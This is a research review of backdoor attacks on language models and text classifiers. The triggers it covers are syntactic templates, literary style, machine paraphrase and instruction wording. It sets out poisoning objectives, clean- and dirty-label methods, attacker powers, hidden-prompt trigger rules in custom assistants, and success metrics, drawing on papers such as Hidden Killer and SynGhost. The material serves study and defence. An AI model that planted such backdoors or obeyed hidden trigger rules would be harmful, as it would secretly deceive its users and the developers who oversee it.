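# Instruction phrasing, paraphrase and syntactic style as backdoor triggers in instruction tuning

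## How a way of writing can act as a backdoor trigger

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, the trigger, and then it produces behaviour the attacker chose, the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. When the trigger "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion, which is the payload. A user who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it by chance.

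Research on backdoors started with image classifiers. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, trace the first attacks on text to 2019 and 2020, when researchers inserted a nonsense token such as "bb", or an unrelated sentence about a 3D movie, into ordinary text. These insertions tend to make the text ungrammatical or incoherent, so they are fairly easy to find. *Hidden Killer* instead used a sentence structure as the trigger, with no fixed words. Later work used literary styles, the characteristic phrasing of paraphrasing programs and the wording of the task instruction as triggers.

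### Instruction tuning and the people who supply its data

A pre-trained language model continues text. In instruction tuning, developers train it further to carry out requests, using a large collection of examples that each pair a request with a good answer. *StatLLaMA* (2026) gives the usual format of an example as an instruction, an optional input, and an output. In a sentiment task, the instruction might be "Is this review positive or negative?", the input "I loved the soup, and I will return next week.", and the output "Positive". Training raises the probability of the output given the instruction and the input together, so an attacker can put a trigger in either one.

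Much instruction-tuning data has come from outsiders. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) split the guidelines that benchmark builders had written for crowdworkers into 61 tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) had more than 1,600 tasks and authors at some twenty institutions. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that this project encouraged anyone to submit, and that OpenAI drew on prompts that customers typed into its online interface. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Instructions as Backdoors* that organisations crowdsource instructions because good ones are expensive to write.

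*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) sorts instruction data into organic (written by people), converted (reformatted from an existing dataset) and synthetic (generated by another model), with hybrids of these. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the synthetic share is growing, which complicates tracing where data came from. Synthetic data reduces the role of anonymous crowdworkers, but a team that downloads someone else's synthetic dataset still has to trust whoever made it.

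### A formal definition

Let x be a clean input and y its correct answer. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, define a backdoor attack with a function g that applies the trigger to an input. For a word trigger, g inserts the word. For a style trigger, g rewrites the whole text. The attacker builds a poisoned set P of pairs (g(x), y*), where y* is the answer that carries the payload, and P joins the clean set C in training. The training procedure then looks for model weights θ that minimise the ordinary loss:

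−Σ log p(y | x, θ), summed over every pair in C ∪ P

This formula treats poisoned pairs the same as clean ones. To achieve a low loss on both sets, the model has to answer x normally and g(x) with the payload, so it must learn to detect some difference between them, which becomes the trigger.

The payload answer y* can be a fixed label, such as "Positive" for every triggered review. In models that write free text it is often the normal answer with an addition. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write it as y ⊕ t: the proper response y, followed by a string t that the attacker wants to spread. (Iwahana and colleagues use t for the trigger, so the symbols do not carry over between papers.)

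An instruction-tuned model takes an instruction I and an input x. An input-level trigger changes the pair (I, x) to (I, g(x)), and the attacker has to produce a new g(x) for every example. An instruction trigger changes the pair to (I*, x), where I* is a reworded instruction that the attacker writes once and reuses with any input.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, argue that writing style can serve as a backdoor trigger because it is irrelevant to the task. They define style as patterns of word choice and sentence construction that are independent of meaning. Rewriting a review to sound like scripture, for example, should not change whether it is favourable. Honest training therefore should not teach a sentiment model to associate scriptural prose with either label, but poisoned training can create that association.

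### What stays constant in each type of trigger

The table applies the main types to the invented soup review.

| Trigger | What the model receives | What every poisoned example shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | I loved the soup, and I will return next week. | Nothing |
| Inserted rare word | I loved the soup, cf and I will return next week. | The token "cf" |
| Added sentence | I loved the soup, and I will return next week. I watched this 3D movie. | The added sentence, word for word |
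| Sentence structure | Because the soup delighted me, I will return next week. | A subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate, in whatever words |
| Style | Verily the pottage gladdened my heart, and I shall return ere the week is past. | A biblical manner, with no single obligatory word |
| Machine paraphrase | The soup was wonderful, and I plan to come back next week. | The habits of the model that did the rewording |
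| Reworded instruction | The review is unchanged, but the instruction now reads "Name the feeling behind this customer's words." | The new instruction, word for word |

The rare word, the added sentence and the reworded instruction are each a fixed string of characters, which a search could in principle find. Of the three, only the instruction looks natural where it appears. Triggers based on structure, style or paraphrase have no fixed string, only a pattern that different words can fill, so they are hard to find by keyword screening, which searches data or prompts for words that look suspicious or recur too often.

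The boundary between the types is less sharp than it appears in the table. Wei and colleagues' biblical-style version of a question about databases contains "betwixt" and "shall", and a model could learn much of that style from a few dozen such words. The types can also overlap. Xu and colleagues' instruction attack changes only the task instruction, and its versions include one in biblical style and one with an unusual sentence structure.

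In this literature, "syntactic trigger" normally means a sentence structure, as it does in *Hidden Killer* and still does in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). But Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, use "syntactically-triggered" for attacks that depend on specific inserted tokens, and they describe this usage as common. They use "semantically-triggered" for backdoors that respond to a topic, such as any question about a certain politician. Findings about "syntactic" triggers in the inserted-token sense are therefore not evidence about sentence structure as a trigger.

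### Wrong labels, right labels and shortcuts

In dirty-label poisoning, the altered examples also carry wrong answers. *Hidden Killer* rewrote a share of the training texts into the trigger structure and gave them all the target label. More recently, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* added triggers to 10% of the examples outside the target class and changed their labels to the target label. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps its correct answer. Wan and colleagues note that such examples get past human checkers and would still work if the victim relabelled the data.

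An attacker can teach a model a false rule with correctly labeled examples by choosing which ones carry the trigger. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger only on reviews that really are positive. Every label is right, but the trigger now always appears with "Positive" in the training set, so relying on it doesn't increase the model's training loss.

Wan and colleagues show the mechanism with a very simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature of the text to get a score s and converts the score into a probability of "Positive". Call the trigger's weight w and let n be the number of times the trigger occurs. For an example with the label "Positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

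−n / (1 + e^s)

The minus sign means that training raises w for every triggered example with a positive label, whether or not the label is correct. If the trigger never occurs in a negative example, nothing pushes w back down. The size of the push depends on s. If the review is plainly positive, with s = 4, one occurrence of the trigger gives a push of only about 0.018, because the other words already explain the label. If the review is plainly negative, with s = −4, and the attacker has relabelled it "Positive", the push is about 0.982, some 55 times as large, because the trigger has to outweigh the other words for the model to predict that label.

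A large language model is not a linear classifier, so this derivation gives an intuition, not a proof. The intuition also applies to ways of writing, because the derivation works for any property the model can detect, including properties other than phrases.

The practical effect of the labels is hard to isolate because experiments tend to differ in several ways at once. *Hidden Killer* used dirty labels and poisoned a fifth of the training data, and BERT (a text encoder from 2018) then gave the target label to 98% of triggered reviews in SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. As one of their comparisons, Xu and colleagues used the same sentence structure on the same dataset, but with correct labels, poisoning ratios as low as 1%, and the instruction-tuned model FLAN-T5. The trigger worked on 30% of reviews in that test. Some of the gap must come from the labels and some from the poisoning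 ratio, but readers cannot separate the two effects using these papers.

Clean-label is a much weaker condition for free text than for classification, where the label must be correct. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) counts a poisoned example as clean-label if its response is meaningful and grammatical, so a fluent answer with some promotional content qualifies.

### Measuring a backdoor

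Suppose a company uses a model to sort support tickets into "billing" and "technical" and to draft replies. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model add a web link to its reply whenever a ticket is written in biblical prose. A tester gives the model 200 tickets in ordinary prose. It sorts 184 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. It also adds the link to 6 of the 200 replies, so its false activation rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is 3%. The tester then rewrites all 200 tickets in biblical prose, and the model adds the link to 170 replies, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 85%.

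Now suppose the payload is a label, and the backdoor should make the model label every biblical ticket "technical". The 80 technical tickets can't help measure this, because "technical" is already their correct label. The model labels 90 of the 120 rewritten billing tickets "technical", so the ASR is 75%. Including the technical tickets, 78 of which the model labels "technical", would raise the figure to 168/200, or 84%, for the same backdoor. *Hidden Killer* and Xu and colleagues both count only inputs whose true label is not the target. The false activation rate should also exclude the technical tickets. If the model labels 12 of the 120 billing tickets "technical" in their original wording, the rate is 10%, and some or all of it may be ordinary error.

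Rewriting can also mislead a model that has no backdoor. In their style paper, Qi and colleagues got an unpoisoned BERT to misclassify 91% of the SST-2 reviews they attacked just by restyling them. They could try several styles and many rewrites until one worked, so a single rewrite in a single style will mislead the model far less often. Still, an ASR for a style trigger is most informative when the same rewritten texts are also tested on an unpoisoned model.

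Wei and colleagues note that a high false activation rate defeats the attacker's purpose, since people soon notice a model that advertises a link to everyone. Style triggers are more prone to false activation than rare tokens, because many people write in a legal style but hardly anyone types "cf" into a support ticket by accident.

### Who the attacker is

Experiments with the same trigger can assume very different powers, and an ASR means little until one knows which.

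The weakest attacker can only contribute data. Wan and colleagues studied an attacker who could add between 50 and 500 examples to a much larger training pool but had no access to the model's weights. They used a phrase as the trigger, with "James Bond" as the example, and poisoned five of ten training datasets. When the poisoned examples had incorrect ("dirty") labels, models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all negative texts that mentioned Bond, averaged over thirteen tasks not used in training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. A contributor can therefore do real harm, but must keep the poisoned examples few and plausible, and cannot control how the developer trains the model.

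Someone who trains a model and then releases it has none of these limits. Das and colleagues observe that earlier studies mostly kept to poisoning ratios of 5% or less, because their attacker had to hide from the developer. A malicious developer can poison most or all of the data and change the training objective. The style attack of Qi and colleagues depends on changing the objective, since it adds a second loss term that rewards the model for telling poisoned examples from clean ones. An outsider who only submits data could not add that term. Wei and colleagues also change the loss. They imagine a company that downloads a model with a poisoned LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and connects the model to its inbox. The attacker then sends in a ticket written in the trigger style.

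The last kind of attacker does not train the model. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers customised assistants such as OpenAI's GPTs, of which users had made more than 3 million. The maker of such an assistant writes a system prompt that its users cannot see, and that prompt can describe a trigger and say what to do when it appears. The formal definition above does not apply, because the weights do not change and there is no poisoned set P; the model is following an instruction in its prompt. It has to recognise the trigger from a description, so the attack works better on more capable models, as Wei and colleagues found when they also tested it. Zhang and colleagues' term "instruction backdoor" is easy to confuse with an instruction trigger, which is the wording of the task itself. In their attack, the hidden prompt contains the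 rule and the trigger is in the input.

A developer who suspects a contributor of poisoning the training data can inspect that data. A company that downloads a finished model can examine only the weights. If the backdoor is a rule in a hidden prompt, cleaning the weights doesn't remove it, but anyone allowed to read the prompt could find it.

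## Sentence structure as a trigger

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues trained text classifiers to give one fixed label to any text that opened with a subordinate clause, as in "When the lights went out, the crowd cheered." They needed an exact way to specify a sentence structure and a program to rewrite ordinary text to fit it.

### Parse templates

A parser is a program that breaks a sentence into nested phrases. It divides "I like apples." into a noun phrase ("I"), a verb phrase ("like apples") and a full stop, then splits the verb phrase into a verb and another noun phrase. In bracket notation, the full analysis is S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBP)(NP(NNS)))(.). Qi and colleagues keep only the top two layers, S(NP)(VP)(.), and call the result a syntactic template. "The man who lives next door likes the apples from our tree." has the same template because all the extra words are inside the noun phrase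 and the verb phrase.

Their trigger was the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.).

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The whole sentence | After the rain stopped, the children went outside. |
| SBAR | A subordinate clause, which opens with a word such as "after", "if" or "because" and cannot stand alone | After the rain stopped |
| , | A comma | , |
| NP | A noun phrase, here the subject of the main clause | the children |
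| VP | A verb phrase: the verb and whatever belongs to it | went outside |
| . | The closing punctuation | . |

The more usual order, "The children went outside after the rain stopped.", has the template S(NP)(VP)(.). Both versions contain the same eight words.

Template matching is strict. The sentence "But after the rain stopped, the children went outside" has a different template from the same sentence without "But", because the conjunction is at the top level. This helps explain why a structure that any English reader would call normal can be very rare in a count of templates.

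### Why a rare template works better

A backdoor forms most easily when the trigger almost never appears in clean data, because every correctly labelled negative review with the same structure weakens the link to "Positive". Qi and colleagues therefore parsed the clean training texts, counted how often each template appeared, and chose the least frequent of the twenty that their rewriting program could produce. In the film review dataset SST-2, that template accounted for 0.01% of the 6,920 training texts, or one text.

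They also tried six templates that varied in frequency against BERT. The figures below come from their tests on SST-2 validation data, but the example sentences are invented.

| Template | Example | Share of clean training texts | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(NP)(VP)(.) | The plot drags. | 32.16% | 88.90% | 86.64% |
| NP(NP)(.) | A charming little film. | 17.20% | 94.23% | 89.72% |
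| S(S)(,)(CC)(S)(.) | The plot drags, but the cast shines. | 5.60% | 95.01% | 90.15% |
| FRAG(SBAR)(.) | Because it never drags. | 1.40% | 95.37% | 89.23% |
| SBARQ(WHADVP)(SQ)(.) | Why did they make this? | 0.02% | 95.80% | 89.82% |
| S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.) | When the plot drags, the cast shines. | 0.01% | 96.94% | 90.35% |

The attack success rate rises as the template gets rarer, as Qi and colleagues expected. The top row is odd, though, because almost a third of clean reviews have the structure S(NP)(VP)(.), yet it still worked as a trigger 89% of the time. A model that responded to this structure alone would classify all those reviews as positive. If half of them were negative, its clean accuracy would drop by about 16 points. BERT's clean accuracy was less than 4 points lower than with the rarest template. BERT must therefore have used some other property of the rewriting to distinguish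 most of the rewritten reviews from clean reviews with the same structure.

That property most likely comes from the program that did the rewriting, the Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Network (SCPN), which Iyyer and colleagues published in 2018. SCPN takes a sentence and a target template, encodes each separately, and generates a new sentence word by word, copying words from the original where it can. Its twenty templates are the most common ones in its own training text, because it was trained on enough examples of those to produce decent sentences. The chosen trigger was therefore rare in the victim's data but common in SCPN's. Qi and colleagues discarded outputs that repeated words or had very high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

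SCPN paraphrased a sentence about there being no pleasure in watching a child suffer as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." It added "you" and replaced "watching" with "see". Small changes like these appear throughout SCPN's output, whatever the template, and a classifier could learn them along with the sentence structure.

### The attack on three classifiers

The main experiments used three datasets. SST-2 contains reviews averaging 19 words. OLID has 11,916 training texts, averaging 25 words, labeled as offensive or not. AG's News has 108,000 training items, averaging 38 words, in four topics. The target labels were "Positive" for SST-2, "Not Offensive" for OLID and "World" for AG's News.

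Qi and colleagues attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, a pre-transformer recurrent network that reads text in both directions. They tested BERT immediately after poisoning and again after further training on clean data only, to see whether the backdoor would survive.

The attack used dirty labels and poisoned 20% of the training set for the BiLSTM and for BERT tested immediately after training, and 30% for BERT that was later trained on clean data. Qi and colleagues chose these rates to get the highest ASR while lowering clean accuracy by less than 2%. At 20%, the attacker controls 1,384 film reviews or 21,600 news items, far more than the 50 to 500 examples that Wan and colleagues allowed their outside contributor. An attacker with that much control more plausibly supplies the whole dataset or the finished model.

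The clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model stands in brackets.

| Task | Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BiLSTM | 93.08% | 76.66% (78.97%) |
| SST-2 | BERT | 98.18% | 90.93% (92.20%) |
| SST-2 | BERT, then clean training | 91.53% | 91.60% (92.20%) |
| OLID | BiLSTM | 98.38% | 77.99% (77.65%) |
| OLID | BERT | 99.19% | 82.54% (82.88%) |
| OLID | BERT, then clean training | 99.03% | 81.26% (82.88%) |
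| AG's News | BiLSTM | 98.49% | 89.28% (90.22%) |
| AG's News | BERT | 99.92% | 94.09% (94.45%) |
| AG's News | BERT, then clean training | 99.52% | 94.32% (94.45%) |

Inserted rare words and inserted sentences did slightly better on SST-2, with an ASR of 100% against BERT. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes triggers based on structure or style as generally less effective than those based on words. In these experiments the gap was small for BERT and almost disappeared on the larger datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more examples to learn an abstract feature than a fixed word, which fits the weaker results on SST-2, the smallest of the three datasets.

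Qi and colleagues also suspected that a model is easier to backdoor with a syntactic trigger if it represents syntax well. To check, they rewrote half of SST-2 with SCPN, froze each attacked model and trained a small classifier on its internal states to tell rewritten texts from originals. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time with the BiLSTM, 96.6% with BERT and 93.2% with a BERT that was trained on clean data after the attack. They read this as proof and add that more powerful models might be more vulnerable.

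The evidence for that is weaker than they claim. On SST-2, the BiLSTM scored much lower than the retrained BERT in the syntax test but had a slightly higher ASR, 93.1% against 91.5%. A model could also score well on the test by detecting any trace of SCPN, since SCPN produced all the rewritten texts and none of the originals. The test shows that the models could recognise the rewriting, but not how much of what they recognised was sentence structure.

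### What people noticed, and what the rewriting lost

To test whether people would spot the trigger, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 normal ones from SST-2 and asked annotators to mark each text as human-written or machine-altered. Three annotators judged each text, and the majority label was used. F1 on the poisoned texts, which combines the share of them that the annotators caught with the share of texts marked as altered that were in fact poisoned, was 72.5 when the trigger was a rare word, 86.8 when it was an inserted sentence, and 9.9 when it was the sentence structure.

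In the sentence-structure test, the annotators scored 89.3 on the normal texts. They would have scored 88.9 by calling all 200 texts human, so they accepted almost everything as human-written. But they judged only whether a text looked human, and rewritten texts are harder to spot among film-review snippets because many of the real ones are fragments. The rewritten texts were also more predictable to a language model than the normal reviews, with an average perplexity of 187 compared with 224.

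None of this shows that the rewriting preserved meaning. One reviewer complained that a film was made with hardly any wit or professionalism, and SCPN's version ended "it was for a slummy Hollywood caper flick", which doesn't quite express a complete thought. Another rewrite began "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter", which is ungrammatical.

Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024) made this objection at length in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*. In one of their examples, SCPN turned the review text "he seems to want both, but succeeds in making neither" into "as he seems to want, he 's in trying and changing". They also measured how close the altered texts were in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a score over 0.8 counts as close agreement. SCPN's rewrites scored 0.17 on SST-2, 0.08 on OLID and 0.05 on AG's News, while texts with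 an inserted word or sentence always scored above 0.8. A grammar checker found 1,844 errors in 600 of the SCPN texts from OLID, compared with 454 in texts with an inserted word.

Hou and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and their figures do not fit well with the earlier ones. Using the same grammar checker on SST-2, Qi and colleagues had found fewer errors in SCPN's rewrites than in texts with inserted words or sentences. Qi and colleagues had removed bad rewrites, which may explain some of the difference. Similarity scores close to zero are also hard to reconcile with the sample pairs in *Hidden Killer*, most of which keep the topic and many of the words. Still, Hou and colleagues' complaint is surely right in direction for longer texts, because a 38-word news item cannot fit into one sentence with two short clauses without losing content.

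Some rewrites lose the original meaning, so the ASR overstates the backdoor's effect by an unknown amount. It is unclear whether "he 's in trying and changing" is praise or criticism, so a model that labels it "Positive" has not clearly been fooled. On OLID, a rewrite that drops the insult really is "Not Offensive". *Hidden Killer* could have measured this effect by testing an unpoisoned model on the rewritten texts, but its results table gives no such ASR. Lost meaning can't fully explain rates of 98% or more on SST-2, and it can explain even less on AG's News, where an unpoisoned model would have to choose "World" from four topics nearly every time.

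### Structures that survive fine-tuning

The template has become a standard test for defences, including those in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. New attacks have changed when the poisoning happens, how many structures serve as triggers and which program rewrites the text.

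*SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) moves the poisoning to an earlier stage. The attacker publishes a general pre-trained model, which users download and fine-tune on trustworthy data for tasks the attacker does not know. No labels exist yet, so the attacker cannot tie a trigger to a label such as "Positive". SynGhost instead uses five sentence structures, one of which is the *Hidden Killer* template. Extra training pulls together the model's internal representations of sentences that share a structure and pushes different structures apart, while a frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to keep the representations of ordinary sentences in place. When a user later trains a classifier on top, each of the five clusters tends to fall under one of the user's labels, and the attacker sends test sentences to find out which.

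Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned BERT on 17 tasks. Averaged over the five triggers, ASR ranged from 85.2% on MNLI, a test of logical inference, to almost 100% on a test of offensive language. The best of three earlier attacks of this kind, which all relied on fixed tokens, exceeded 80% on only 11 of the tasks. These percentages have a different baseline from those in *Hidden Killer*, because the target is whichever label the model assigns most often to sentences with a given structure. With two labels, one always gets at least half the sentences, so an ASR of 50% would be no evidence of a backdoor.

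The poisoned models also lost accuracy on some tasks. On QNLI, a question-answering test, their clean accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 84.0% for an unpoisoned model. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning only part of the network, and they report that the gap shrinks to one or two points when users train all of it. Models poisoned with rival attacks lost a similar amount of accuracy under the same conditions, which supports this explanation. The researchers tested models only up to about 1.5 billion parameters and did not test text generation.

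SynGhost's more lasting contribution may be its examination of where BERT stores grammar. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of each of BERT's twelve layers to see which grammatical facts they could recover. In one test, the classifiers predicted the sequence of top-level phrases in a sentence, which is what a parse template records. They did best at this, and at predicting the depth of the parse tree, when trained on the middle layers, and did badly at both when trained on the bottom layers. Sensitivity to word order was strongest in the middle and upper layers.

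Another test measured subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer, so a model that used only neighbouring words would get it wrong. With one such distracting noun, the sensitivity score was −5.6 at layer 1, 31.0 at layer 8 and 18.5 at layer 12. With four, it peaked at layer 9. BERT's middle layers thus represent which word is the subject, an ability learned in ordinary pre-training. An attacker who uses sentence structure as a trigger therefore only needs poisoned data that connects a feature the model already computes to a new output.

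Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that the attack depends on the model separating sentence structures in its middle layers. Adding training for this separation to the poisoning raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 74 points on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, but by only about 3 points on the short texts of the offensive-language task.

They also looked at which words a backdoored BERT attended to in one poisoned review. It put high weight on the opening "when" and the punctuation, and low weight on "bad" and "boring". An unpoisoned BERT put more weight on the emotional words. Attention weights are a weak guide to what causes a model's answer, and this is a single example, but it suggests the model may represent the "structure" as little more than a conjunction at the start and a comma in the middle. All seven sample rewrites in *Hidden Killer* open with "when", "as", "that", "because"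 or "if".

### Newer rewriting programs and larger models

Hou and colleagues combined the *Hidden Killer* template with the subjunctive mood, the verb form in "If the film were shorter, I would like it more." The two fit together well because English conditionals often begin with the subordinate clause. They fine-tuned a large language model to do the rewriting instead of using SCPN. They attacked instruction-tuned models with 3, 8 and 72 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 5% on AG's News to 30% on SST-2.

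| Model | SST-2, structure only | SST-2, structure and mood | AG's News, structure only | AG's News, structure and mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.13% | 99.78% | 99.91% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.55% | 99.18% | 99.96% | 99.86% |
| Qwen2 72B | 93.64% | 99.67% | 99.98% | 99.70% |

The original trigger still worked on these much larger models, though on SST-2 it did worse than it had on BERT. This gives little support to the idea that stronger models are more vulnerable. The attack had a higher ASR on the 72-billion-parameter model than on the two smaller ones, but that model belongs to a different family.

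Adding the mood helped on SST-2 but made no real difference on AG's News, where the attack had no room to improve. The improvement on SST-2 may not come from the mood, because SCPN wrote the structure-only texts and a far better program wrote the texts with both features. The comparison therefore changes both the trigger and the rewriter. Clean accuracy doesn't help in judging the attack either. On AG's News, the unpoisoned Llama 3.2 3B scored 57% and the poisoned versions about 94%, evidently because only the poisoned ones had trained on the task.

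When Hou and colleagues tested the mood without the sentence structure, ASR was 87% to 89% on SST-2 and 93% to 96% on AG's News. They conclude that each feature can trigger the backdoor by itself, although they report this test only for the mood. Every poisoned training example had both features, so nothing in training taught the model to require both. This gives an attacker flexibility, but it also means that ordinary conditional sentences could trigger the payload by accident.

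The new rewriter produced more fluent text, with 89 grammatical errors in the OLID sample compared with 1,844 for SCPN. Similarity to the original rose to between 0.74 and 0.90. But rewriting a review in the subjunctive often reverses its meaning. One review praises a film for its "spirit of iconoclastic abandon", while the rewrite begins "If only it had the spirit of iconoclastic abandon", which implies that the film lacks it. The similarity score doesn't reflect this reversal because the two texts share a topic and most of their words.

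In *Syntactic paraphrase-based synthetic data generation for backdoor attacks against Chinese language models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that the method also works in Chinese. They also had large language models rewrite texts into fixed structures, and they report success rates of almost 100% on three tasks. Their poisoned texts had lower perplexity and fewer grammatical errors than texts from earlier Chinese attacks that altered individual characters.

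### Correlations that nobody planted

Models can also learn from ordinary data to use sentence patterns as cues. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies whether language models come to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area, or domain, such as geography. In its main example, a model correctly answers "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" It also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same kinds of words in the same order.

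Their templates list the part of speech of each word, whereas *Hidden Killer* uses parse templates. "Where is Paris located?" becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A part-of-speech template is more specific than a parse template, since adding one adjective changes it, but it ignores how the words group into phrases.

Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a domain when it is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole, that is, when P(template | domain) is far larger than P(template). For example, if a question pattern makes up 30% of geography questions but 1% of all questions, a model could guess "geography" from the pattern without understanding the words and usually be right in training.

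To control the correlation, they built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object through one of 17 relations, such as country, occupation or genre. They gave each relation its own part-of-speech template and kept the wording deliberately vague about the relation. For the country relation, they wrote that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the object. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, to supply the object, using both base and instruction-tuned versions at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

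The tests varied the wording in five ways and also compared the template used for a fact in training (in-domain) with a template from another domain (cross-domain). The table illustrates the changes with questions about Paris and shows the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model's scores on the Wikipedia facts.

| Condition | What changes | Illustration | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
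| Exact | Nothing | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Words, but not their meaning or grammatical classes | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Words change to opposites in the same pattern | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Random words fill the same pattern | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | The pattern, but not the meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

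In the exact condition, moving a fact into another domain's template cut accuracy by 0.41 to 0.57, averaging 0.51 across the six models. Accuracy fell as much in the largest models as in the smallest, and instruction tuning made little difference. Replacing words with their opposites inside the familiar template barely reduced accuracy.

The task partly explains these large drops. Its sentences are so vague that their form is the only clue to which fact the model should supply. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model was given the subject Catalonia in a template that training had reserved for what kind of thing the subject is. It answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain", which is reasonable for a model that had learned what the template stood for. The experiment shows that models readily use grammar as a cue when nothing else tells the examples apart, but not that they would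 prefer grammar to a clear statement in words.

The disfluent condition also limits the claim, because in-domain accuracy was between 0.07 and 0.28 in all six models. If the sequence of grammatical classes were enough, random words in the right classes should have worked about as well as synonyms. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore not typical of the controlled results. In the sample sentences for the country relation, the synonym and antonym versions keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a" in place, while the disfluent version replaces nearly all of them. The models may have learned that pattern of small words, much as the backdoored BERT in *SynGhost* attended to "when" and the punctuation.

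Shaib and colleagues then tested released models for the same effect, using tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection that attaches fixed wordings to each dataset. On tweets from Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B's score with synonyms fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both settings.

The evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 is much weaker. Shaib and colleagues could not see which wording each example had in training, so they counted an example as in-domain under any template that had led the model to the right answer. A model whose answers vary with the wording for reasons unrelated to domain would do better with close synonyms of wordings that had already worked than with synonyms of wordings that had failed. The test would therefore show a drop for that model too. Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores on Sentiment140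 are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few test items. Shaib and colleagues call these results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2, and they did not study reasoning models. They also found that a mismatch between sentence pattern and subject can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The Wikipedia experiment and the layer tests in *SynGhost* help explain why backdoors based on grammar are possible. Models already represent sentence structure. Even without a special objective or a rare word, ordinary training will link a structure to an output if the structure predicts that output in the training data.

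Deliberate poisoning is harder than this experiment suggests. In the Wikipedia data, every example had the correlation, and no competing clue suggested a different answer. A poisoned review usually still contains words that suggest its true label, and the trigger has to override them. An attacker who can alter only a small share of the data must also teach the rule from few examples, in a training set where many other sentence patterns have legitimate uses. Shaib and colleagues used no hidden payload and did not vary the share of examples with the correlation, so their results do not show how much poisoned data an attacker would need.

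Their work complicates the search for backdoors. If a model's answers change when someone rearranges a sentence, the cause may be an attack or a dataset in which one kind of question always came in the same form. An investigator would have to find a specific and unwanted payload before concluding that anyone had planted a backdoor.

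## Literary style and machine paraphrase as triggers in text classifiers

*Hidden Killer* uses a sentence template that suits short texts and depends on a program that can produce only twenty sentence structures. From 2021 to 2023, researchers tried less constrained rewriting. They first rewrote reviews and news items in the style of scripture or poetry, then had a chatbot reword them in no particular style, and later had a language model write correctly labelled examples in almost any style.

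### Turning a review into scripture

For *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues needed a program that could change a text's style without changing its meaning. Such programs are hard to train because few texts exist in two styles. Nobody has written the same film review in both modern and Biblical English. They used STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), which comes from *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020). STRAP creates the missing pairs itself:

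1. A paraphrasing model rewords sentences from the Bible and other sources into plainer English, which removes much of their style.
2. For each style, a separate model learns to turn the plain versions back into the originals.
3. To restyle a new text, the user runs the model for the chosen style.

STRAP's own evaluation shows a trade-off between style and meaning. On one dataset, choosing words more randomly raised its accuracy at hitting the target style from 67.7% to 76.8%, but lowered similarity to the original text from 72.5 to 62.9 and fluency from 90.4 to 77.4.

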